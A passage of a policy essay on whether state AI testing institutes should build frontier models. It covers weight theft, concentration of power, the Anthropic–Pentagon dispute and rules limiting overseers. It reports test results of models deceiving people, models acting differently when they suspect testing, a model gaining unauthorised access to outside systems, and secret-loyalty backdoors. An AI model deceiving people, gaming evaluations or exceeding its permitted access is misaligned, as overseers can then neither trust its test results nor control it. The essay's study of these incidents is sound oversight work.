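| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

These percentages are not estimates of how often the models would do this in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results were fabricated, so it might have behaved better if real people had been at stake. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that somebody was testing their conduct, and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-5.5's zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because its main stated reasons for stopping were practical obstacles.

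Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task. They could not confirm this without details of how Anthropic trained the model. Building a state model would not have revealed those details, though AISI could test the general idea by training an open-weight model with the same kind of reward.

### The security changes

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could resume most of its testing. It had made three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre:

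- Tighter controls limit what agents can reach on the internet.
- Monitoring follows tests as they run, so that it can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its instructions, and check that it can solve the task in the intended way.

The pause also left Britain without its most demanding cyber tests for about two months, during which Anthropic and OpenAI released several new models. AISI called the changes the first phase of its work.

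AISI also had to investigate its own conduct, which is a mild form of the fourth step from overseer to developer. Although no law required it to, it published its mistakes and shared the transcripts with METR, a non-profit evaluator, for independent review. An institute with a popular product to protect might have been slower to publish.

### Theft from a second site

A different danger begins at level 3, where the institute holds model weights that could be stolen. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of losing a model to thieves in a given year, and an institute with a copy has a 5% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. If a foreign spy agency had a 50% chance of robbing the developer, the same 5% risk at the institute would raise the total only to 52.5%. A second copy therefore adds more to the total risk when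 the developer's own copy is well protected.

If an institute kept copies of four developers' models, a thief could steal all four in one break-in. Government ownership does not guarantee security. For example, the NSA lost control of its own hacking tool, EternalBlue.

Large model files are easier to protect because they take longer to copy. Copying a model as large as Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, takes about six hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the institute limits outgoing data to a thousandth of that speed, copying takes about 260 days, which gives security staff far longer to notice. A small research site can accept such a limit, but it would be much harder for a service that sends answers to thousands of officials. Thieves could still carry a copy out on a disk, so the institute would need to strictly control who enters the building and what they bring.

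Most overseers can avoid much of this risk by testing closed models on the developer's servers and keeping only open weights themselves. A state developer cannot avoid it this way, because its own model would be a new target. It would also face dangers during development, and AISI's October statement on best practice warns that risks are now emerging at that earlier stage.

### Developers' incidents and the need to handle dangerous models

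AISI's testers were evidently not unusually careless, since the companies did no better. Järviniemi and colleagues list incidents in 2026 at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic disclosed three from its own cyber tests, and Google said one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. But each additional organisation that runs such tests creates another chance of a mistake, so an overseer should repeat a developer's dangerous test only when it has a reason to.

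Woodward and Rogoyski object to describing OpenAI's incident as models going "rogue", because this draws attention away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They regard containment as something any organisation can practise on its own computers without owning a frontier model. If they are right, an overseer can learn to test models safely before it knows how to build frontier models.

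A more important reply is that an overseer cannot judge dangerous models if it never handles them. AISI's work partly supports this. AISI saw deception directed at real people only because it gave capable models difficult tasks with few restrictions, and it had not expected behaviour that severe.

But the follow-up measured the behaviour far more thoroughly without putting outsiders at risk. An overseer can do much of this work in simulations, but newer models increasingly detect them, so some tests will need real software and carefully limited connections to the outside world. For those tests, the overseer needs people watching who can stop a run before anything reaches an outsider.

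## State frontier development and the concentration of power

A state laboratory could keep its agents contained and its weights safe and still be dangerous, because of what a government could do with a model that works. The argument for this has three premises:

- A company can refuse a government that depends on it, but no outsider can refuse a government that has its own frontier models.
- AI can do the work of officials and soldiers, whose own refusals have limited what leaders can do.
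- A body that builds models and also reviews its rivals' models can delay them and learn from them.

This argument holds even if the government that sets up the laboratory has good intentions, because its successors would inherit the model, the chips and the engineers.

### Why leaders have needed other people

In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A leader who wants to do something illegal usually needs many people's cooperation, and any of them can refuse or warn others. If 1,000 people have to take part and each independently has a 1% chance of speaking out, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. With ten people, it is about 90%. Real colleagues influence one another, so a large conspiracy is more likely to stay secret than the first figure implies, but the number of people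 still matters a great deal.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that very capable AI could reduce the number of people needed to seize power so far that a small group, or even one person, could do it in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or a general could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. Someone who controls a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which it would act on only after passing security tests and entering military service. Or a few people could have sole use of a model that is far better than any other at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

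Armies still consist mostly of people, so the replacement of soldiers by AI is a forecast, but AI is closer to replacing office workers. Suppose an agency collects 10 million messages a day and an analyst can read 500. Reading them all would take 20,000 analysts, and if the programme were illegal, at least one of them would probably leak it. If the messages average 200 tokens, a model could read them all for about $2,000 a day at $1 per million tokens, and a handful of engineers could run it.

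Davidson and colleagues think the danger can come from companies as well as governments. The head of an AI company would also be well placed to plant a secret loyalty in its models. They recommend that developers, public or private, enforce rules against using AI to seize power, audit models for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

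Auditing for secret loyalties requires the skills of levels 3 and 4, because a secret loyalty is a kind of backdoor and researchers learn to find backdoors by planting them. Fear of a coup is therefore a reason for an overseer to have those skills, even if it is also a reason to oppose level 5. Other safeguards would be harder to keep if the state were the developer. A rule that the model must not help with a coup is weak if the people it is meant to restrain control the weights, because they can train away the model's refusals. A government that relies on its own model for everything also loses the protection of having several suppliers.

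### The uses Anthropic refused

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether a company's refusal restrains a government. The military began using Claude in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's account of what followed. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

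The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both men did this on social media, and neither cited any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, 2026). The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

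The government's side has a serious case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the technology will do for them. Voters can also remove a government, but they cannot remove Amodei. The counterargument is that allowing only lawful uses restrains a government only as well as the law does, and legislators wrote most surveillance law when reading everybody's messages would have required a huge number of analysts.

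### Conflicting rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts have disagreed throughout.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | For Anthropic, in a preliminary ruling |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Refused to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | For Anthropic; set the designation aside |
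| 25 September | D.C. Circuit appeals court | For the government, by two votes to one |

The two courts saw different things at stake. In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military gets its AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Both later voted for the government. Their worry about unpredictability would apply equally to a model the Pentagon trained itself.

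In California, Judge Rita Lin was much more sceptical. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, Lin found that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, and she barred the administration from enforcing the measures meant to cut the company off from the federal government.

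The cases concern parallel designations under different laws, so both later rulings can stand for now. The Pentagon may currently keep Claude out of its own systems, but the wider ban is unenforceable. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

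### Whether the refusal was a real check

The Pentagon was able to turn quickly to another supplier after the refusal. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, though that does not show that OpenAI agreed to either of the two uses.

Suppliers can check a government by refusing a particular use of their models only if all the capable suppliers refuse. Suppose there are three, each with a 50% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is one in eight. If the government would punish the first supplier for refusing, and this would cut the other two's chances of refusing to 20% each, the chance that all three refuse falls to one in fifty.

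The government has also made it harder for all AI companies to refuse certain uses of their technology. On 5 June, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If agencies follow it strictly, a company can still decline to sell to them, but it cannot set conditions on how they use what it sells. The government weakened this check on its power through procurement policy, which did not require it to train its own models.

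Still, the refusal had value because it made the disagreement public, and courts and voters learned that the Pentagon wanted no company limits on lawful uses. If a state laboratory had received the same demand, its director might have complied without anyone outside finding out. The 180-day removal period also suggests that replacing an embedded model takes time. The NSA reportedly kept using Mythos while its parent department fought Anthropic in court. Anthropic had not given up its conditions, since they did not prohibit hacking foreign networks. But the government evidently needed the model, and that need gives a leading developer some bargaining power that a state model would remove.

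The first premise is therefore partly right. A private developer's refusal does little to stop a government but is a fairly good way to alert others, and state development would weaken both effects. The premise goes too far in implying that nobody could refuse a government with its own models. Engineers at the government's laboratory could resign, and most could earn more elsewhere. Legislators could also cut the laboratory's budget. However, if the work was classified, an engineer who publicly explained a resignation could go to prison.

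### Influence over releases without a state model

In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the White House was deciding which organisations could use new models before their general release. Developers had previously chosen these early users themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar scheme, Daybreak. One of CNBC's sources said the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving access.

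A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". The report's sources were anonymous, so it would not settle the matter alone, but it is consistent with the limited launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI accepted the government's request but said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", according to the risk analysis company RANE (2026).

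Complaints came from both parties. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models put the country's AI strategy at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Five Democratic senators asked what standards the administration used to judge a model, which agencies decided and under what legal authority, and what companies could do if they disagreed (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

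Early access is valuable, so secret control over it invites abuse. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but not the Democratic one. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the public would have no obvious way of finding out.

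The administration gained this influence without building a frontier model, so forbidding an overseer to train models would not have prevented any of these events. Its leverage came from export-control law and from the example it had made of Anthropic. Its influence extended abroad when the White House asked companies to withhold models from British testers. Testing could at most supply reasons for a restriction, and the government's testing capacity was modest. Anyone who worries about state power over AI should therefore look first at legal powers and the limits on them.

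Building a state model could still have made the situation worse, because it would have made the government's existing power to block a release easier to use. The June export controls also hurt the government, since they cut off parts of the NSA, and the administration lifted them after weeks of negotiations with Anthropic. If agencies had had a state model of similar ability, they could have done without Anthropic's for much longer, and the government would have been under less pressure to compromise.

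### Reviewing rivals while competing with them

An overseer with early access to a model can collect transcripts that a competitor would pay for. In the earlier example of 100 cyber tasks, the transcripts could contain up to 50 billion tokens, 500 times as much text as the example fine-tuning job. A testing institute has little use for an imitation of the model, but a state developer would have an obvious use for one and would already have the data to train it.

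The overseer's other advantage is that it can delay company releases. Suppose a state laboratory usually matches a company's model three months after the company finishes it. If the overseer spends two months reviewing each company model before release, customers see a lead of only one month. Each review might be justified on its own, and the companies would have trouble proving that the overseer was slow on purpose, particularly if the test results were classified.

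No government is known to have done this with AI, because no overseer builds frontier models. The premise is a prediction based on incentives, but a fairly safe one, because it could come true without anyone acting in bad faith. A manager who runs both teams would only have to give the testers fewer staff than the builders.

Owning shares in a developer would create a similar conflict of interest for the government. According to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), senior Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about the government acquiring shares or a portion of their profits. A government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial reason to delay its reviews of Google's models.

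### The dispute over nationalisation

In the R Street article, Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns companies outright, and "soft" forms such as share stakes and profit-sharing. He criticises Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of the large AI companies. Thierer argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials who co-own AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also sees a danger to free speech. He thinks taxes and general regulation can deal with the problems that nationalisation is supposed to solve.

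His argument is strong against a government takeover of the industry but weaker against a public laboratory that works alongside private ones, since the companies would still compete and customers could ignore the laboratory's model. The danger to speech also does not depend on ownership, because a government that decides which models may launch can secretly demand changes to their outputs, which the Center for American Progress also fears.

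In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) sets out the opposite case, which the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made in May, and then replies to it. Baig and Annett compare AI with nuclear technology, which states control because it can produce both energy and weapons. They add that a few companies are building systems on which whole economies may depend, and that this economic power can become political power without public ownership. They also argue that the public deserves a share of the profits because it paid for the early research and produced the training data.

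Khanna answers that governments can restrict access to uranium but not to software that people worldwide have already downloaded, and that state-run laboratories would probably build less capable AI. He accepts that the case is strongest for frontier models and weak for chips and the thousands of companies that build applications.

Baig and Annett are right that private concentration is a danger. Davidson and colleagues' scenarios include company executives, who are unelected. But public ownership transfers that power to the state instead of dispersing it, and the state already controls the police, the courts' enforcement officers and the army. Nationalisation would also remove the outside suppliers that can refuse the state, whereas a public laboratory alongside private ones would leave them in place. The effect of public ownership depends on who in the state holds the shares. A fund that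 collects dividends but has no vote would share the profits without giving ministers control of the models, so the fairness argument does not require state control.

A more modest view is that public capacity offsets private concentration. Sitaraman and Pascal's worry about contractors who withhold their products supports this view to some extent. If only three companies have capable models, a publicly owned fourth model reduces what any of them can demand from the government. But it does not disperse power as a fourth company would, because the state also regulates the other three. Skilled testers with a right of access provide most of the same check on companies, with very little of the danger.

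### How much power each level adds

| Level | Power it adds to a government | Main limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judging documents | Knowledge of companies' plans and weaknesses | Gives no use of any model |
| 2. Testing through an interface | Early warning of new abilities, and reasons to delay a release | The developer can cut off access |
| 3. Inspecting and fine-tuning | The skill to remove a model's refusals | Open models trail the best closed ones |
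| 4. Training small models | Little beyond level 3 | The models are too weak to be useful |
| 5. Training frontier models | Abilities that nobody else may have, and a choice of what the model refuses | Needs many engineers and a very large budget |
| 6. Operating frontier models | The means to replace officials in large numbers | Courts, legislators and the remaining staff |

Power becomes most concentrated through the use of models. A government can run a model as a service without having trained it, by downloading open weights or buying a licence with no conditions. The imaginary surveillance programme needed access to everyone's messages, a cheap model that could read them and a government willing to break the law. The Pentagon dispute was also about what the military could do with Claude. It mattered who had trained Claude only because the trainer had set conditions.

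Level 3 skills in a testing institute add little to the concentration of power, even though they include removing refusals. Any agency can hire a few engineers to fine-tune an open-weight model, and an institute that does so to measure the danger does not by itself give the police access to the model. The main thing to monitor is whether the institute shares its models with agencies that would like to use them.

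A state model well behind the frontier would add little to a government's capabilities, because the government can already download open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones. A state model a year behind would give the government no exclusive advantage in hacking or weapons design and would barely reduce the companies' bargaining power. It would still be capable enough to sort messages or draft decisions on benefit claims.

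State development could also make a government more willing to use AI in sensitive areas. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and an American or British defence ministry would hesitate to put one in its command systems for fear of a backdoor. A domestic model with known training data would remove that objection, even if it was a year old. Whether this concentrates power depends partly on whether the model is published. Opposition parties, journalists and foreign researchers can all run an open model such as Apertus and check it for hidden loyalties, while only the government could run or check a secret model of the same size.

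## Rules that give an overseer capacity while limiting its use

A government gains power from a model mainly by using it, so a legislature could let an overseer have engineers and computers but restrict what it does with them. Each restriction has drawbacks, and an ambitious director or minister could get around most of them.

### A ceiling on training compute

Suppose a law forbids an overseer to train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Level 4 research would fit within this limit. The largest model in the data-poisoning study took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, and a follow-up with 70 billion weights would take about 6 × 10²³. A run at the limit would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about five days, or cost about $1.4 million in rented chips. Level 5 would not fit, because even the low estimate for a frontier run in 2026 is 350 times the limit. The larger Apertus model would take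 about six times the limit, so another body would have to build any public reference model of that size.

The ceiling on training computation stops a research team from growing into a state developer one run at a time. Auditors can check compliance fairly easily, since large runs show up in a supercomputer's logs and in rental bills. But an overseer could stop a run just below the limit, call the saved copy a new project and continue training it. The law therefore has to count all the computation in a model's history, including reinforcement learning.

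The main drawback is that the overseer could not train a matched pair of models from scratch to find the cause of a behaviour that appears only in models above the ceiling. A legislature could reduce this problem by voting to allow a particular larger experiment.

Better training methods would weaken the ceiling over time. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations can already match DeepSeek's V3 from December 2024 and, if the trend continues, would match a 2026 frontier model in about five and a half years. The legislature could keep the ceiling fixed, lower it as methods improve, or tie it to the size of companies' runs. The table is based on the assumption that companies' largest runs triple in size each year.

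| Type of ceiling | Limit in 2026 | Limit in 2028 | Limit in 2030 | Operations needed in 2026 to match the 2030 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁵, under a fifth of a frontier run |
| Falling with better methods | 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| Tied to company runs (1/350) | 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 × 10²⁷, about 15 frontier runs |

The ceiling that falls over time keeps the overseer's best model about as capable as it is now, but by 2030 it would forbid repeating the largest poisoning run. The ceiling tied to the companies' computing keeps the overseer equally far behind them in computing, but lets it build something much more powerful than any 2026 model. A fixed ceiling that the legislature reviews every two years seems the best compromise.

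Open-weight models are a bigger problem. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on 100 million tokens takes at most 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, less than 0.2% of the ceiling. If the law also counts the computation that Moonshot put into the model, the fine-tuning is almost certainly illegal and the overseer can no longer do much of its level 3 work. If it doesn't, the overseer can have a model only months behind the frontier with very little computation of its own. On cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute measured that gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, and it has narrowed since.

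The law should probably exempt published weights from a compute ceiling, since anyone can download them. With that exemption, the ceiling cannot limit how capable an overseer's models are, but it can still prevent the state from building up a frontier training team inside the overseer. Other rules have to govern how the overseer uses its models.

### Keeping models and weights inside the institute

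A ban on running models for other departments would stop the institute from gaining outside users, so its budget would not come to depend on a popular service.

The institute could evade the ban by giving the department the weights to run itself, or by lending its engineers for a "pilot". A broader rule would let other departments have only the tools and models that the institute publishes for everyone. Departments could still get a lot of useful help this way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. A model that the institute had trained to stop refusing dangerous requests would be unsafe to publish, so it would have to stay inside the institute.

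The drawback is that a department with an urgent need could not get help from some of the government's best AI engineers. It would have to hire its own or pay a company, and might get a worse system.

If the institute deletes developers' weights after a test, thieves have less time to steal them, and a later government won't find a store of private models to run. But deletion is hard to prove, because an inspector can confirm that a file is gone from one disk but not that nobody made another copy.

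It would help if the developer encrypted the weights before sending them and kept part of the key on a device it controls. After the test, it would destroy that part, making every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. Somebody could still copy the weights during the test, when the chips have to work with them unencrypted. The institute could also keep its test transcripts and train an imitation of the model on them, so the rule has to forbid that too.

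Once the institute deletes its copy of a model, it cannot repeat a test on exactly the same model if an accident happens a year later. To make that possible, the developer could keep an archived copy while the institute keeps a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole file. If even one weight had changed, the fingerprint would no longer match. For now, the deletion rule would change little for AISI, because it appears to test closed models without holding their weights.

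### Separating testers from spies and from builders

A wall between oversight and intelligence staff is meant to stop an agency from using a safety test to prepare an attack. But a complete wall would also cut testers off from some of the best hackers in government and from people who know what foreign attackers are trying to do. Britain has chosen close contact. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025. A ministerial answer to the UK Parliament also lists the Laboratory for AI Security Research among AISI's partners.

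A one-way wall between intelligence staff and testers would preserve much of the benefit. Intelligence staff could tell testers about threats, but testers could share findings about a model with them only if the developer received the findings at the same time. The developer would then learn of every way around its safeguards without case-by-case bargaining in the equities process. Intelligence agencies might share less in return. A minister in charge of both sides could also ask for a private briefing, so the law would need to require a record of such requests. The American system would not meet this standard, because the NSA both evaluates models and uses them.

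If a government wants a public model, it can have a separate public laboratory build it, so that testers do not have to judge their own institute's product. The laboratory and the overseer need separate funding and management, because a minister in charge of both would still have a reason to want good results for the public model. The laboratory should get no confidential information about companies' models, and the overseer should publish its tests of the laboratory's models as it does for other developers' models.

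Separating the builders from the testers means hiring and paying two teams from a small pool of engineers, and the testers would learn less from the builders. Secondments could restore some contact between the teams, provided that returning staff do not test models they helped to make.

### A duty to publish

A duty to publish would make it hard for an overseer to suppress a finding because a minister or a company disliked it. The law might require a report within 90 days of each test, with the method and the main results. If the overseer withheld a report, it would have to say so publicly and send the full text to a committee of legislators. A public count of tests and reports would also show how many of the US testing centre's evaluations outsiders cannot read.

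The obvious way to avoid this duty is to classify the results, and legislators with security clearance can check only some of those decisions. An overseer could also publish late, write a summary too vague to be useful, or skip a test that might embarrass somebody. Publishing a list of tests in advance would make it harder to skip one.

Publishing an overseer's report could help attackers. Where access is voluntary, a company that expects bad publicity may also stop cooperating. The overseer can reduce both problems by delaying or redacting the report while keeping the rules of the whole process public.

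The unpublished US framework for voluntary testing shows the problems such secrecy can cause. On 4 August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies the White House had not briefed might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn which companies the framework covers. Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) feared that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

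The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and remained so in mid-October.

Other regulators publish a good deal. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical AI as "strong" on accountability, though this is one analyst's judgement. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, runs a database of harmful events, and can order a recall. Rost also warns that disclosure helps less when a model detects a test and behaves differently, because the published result may mislead even if the overseer has hidden nothing.

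### Charters, fixed terms and audits

All the rules above could go in a statutory charter, which sets out an overseer's duties in law so that a minister cannot change them by memo. A fixed term for the director, with dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, would make it harder to remove them for an unwelcome finding. The legislature's own staff could audit whether the overseer was doing its job and keeping to its limits.

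None of these rules stops a government from cutting the budget or leaving the director's post empty. It could also appoint an ally, whom the fixed term would protect from the next government. A charter can also go out of date. One written in 2020 might have covered face recognition in detail and left out language models. Broad duties with narrow prohibitions would last longer than a detailed list of tests.

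The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office is a discouraging precedent. Congress created it by law in 1983, but the Pentagon cut it back in a reorganisation under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. A 12 August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a new audit by the GAO, Congress's auditor, which found that the reorganisation had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Neither the statute nor the prospect of an audit prevented the cut, though the audit did give Congress evidence to act on.

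### Several overseers instead of one

Governments can also limit an overseer's power by not relying on it alone. Several public bodies or countries could test the same model, and private auditors could share the work. If three testers each have an 80% chance of finding a fault and work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 99.2%.

They are rarely independent, however. If there is a 10% chance that something stops all three from testing, the combined chance falls to about 89%. The White House's request in September could have done this to foreign testers by keeping new models from all of them at once. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations like AISI in ten other countries, but an eleventh would have added little protection while the same companies obeyed the same government. Shared software is a smaller common weakness, since a fault in Inspect could mislead every institute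 that uses it.

Extra testers also need staff, and each one could cause an accident or leak a developer's secrets. If responsibilities overlap, each body may assume that another is checking a particular danger. A sensible division would have one body lead each type of test and a second repeat a sample of its work.

### CAISSI's troubles in 2026

CAISI, the American testing centre, is a good case for these rules because its independence weakened even though it never had a frontier model. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. According to Transformer, people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called Fall's departure a resignation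 in one part of an August letter to the Commerce Secretary and, citing press reports, a removal in another. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has filled in since.

Its publication record is mixed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Evaluates Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, and later publishes the findings |
| May 2026 | The Commerce Department removes details of testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website |
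| June 2026 | Administration officials tell the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews |
| July 2026 | Publishes a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI |
| November 2026 | Publishes draft guidance on how to run one kind of evaluation |

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the June order, which the Journal based on unnamed sources. The pause was to last while the government carried out the president's executive order. Members of both parties criticized the June order. Senator Budd, a Republican, called for CAISI to resume publishing research on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Khanna, a Democrat, asked in August what had justified the June order.

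The pause was not total, but the exception, the UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3, covered only hacking. Khanna complained that recent evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told CAISI in its AI plan to study these and publish "as appropriate". That phrase left officials free to withhold the findings without breaking the plan, so a legal duty to publish would need tighter wording.

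The November document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability a model gives its user, for example in making a weapon. The guidance could help other testers, but the public cannot learn from it how any American model performed.

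Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, according to the report, which ABC News carried on 8 November. Some critics fear the White House is politicising safety decisions and that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

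The second reading has some support. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls, but that its results had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among people with access to the president. Protecting a testing body's independence achieves little if nobody consults it. But the White House could publish an order giving the centre a formal advisory role, which would bring the same influence and leave a record. An informal arrangement makes it hard to discover whether anyone asked for a finding to be changed, so the administration should have to explain why it needs one.

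A compute ceiling and a deletion rule would not have changed any of these events. A duty to publish would have been the most useful rule, although the administration would probably have claimed a national security exception in June, and someone outside the executive would need the power to review that claim. A protected term might have kept Burns in the job, but it would not have stopped Fall from leaving. A legal deadline for filling the post might have ended the vacancy sooner.

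The centre has no statutory charter. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write the centre's duties into law, raise its authorised funding to $20 million and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it to a different department altogether, because the Commerce Department's mission of economic growth can conflict with safety. One candidate is the Pentagon, but that would put the civilian testers in the same department as the NSA and make it much harder to keep the two separate.

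### Britain's institute has no founding statute either

AISI has published far more than CAISSI this year, including an account of its own mistakes, but its legal basis is no stronger. It is a directorate of a ministry, and no statute sets out its duties or protects its leaders. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

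The government has since become more willing to legislate. In September it declined to back a bill to ban superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A month later its AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in a speech that praised the factory inspectorate of 1833, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan said that Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but that they achieved little until the state had inspectors. AISI, by contrast, has the experts but no legislation to back them.

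The difference in openness between AISI and CAISSI therefore comes from political support and habit, and a British minister could order AISI to stop publishing without asking Parliament. Like CAISSI, AISI is close to the head of government, but its ties are more public. The Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung would be both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, so anyone worried about the dual role can know about it.

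A short act could put AISI's present practices into law. It could require the institute to publish its results, give its director a fixed term and bar it from running models for other departments, without giving it any power over companies. Adding a right of access to models would make the act more useful, but companies would fight that provision much harder, and the dispute could delay the rest of the act.
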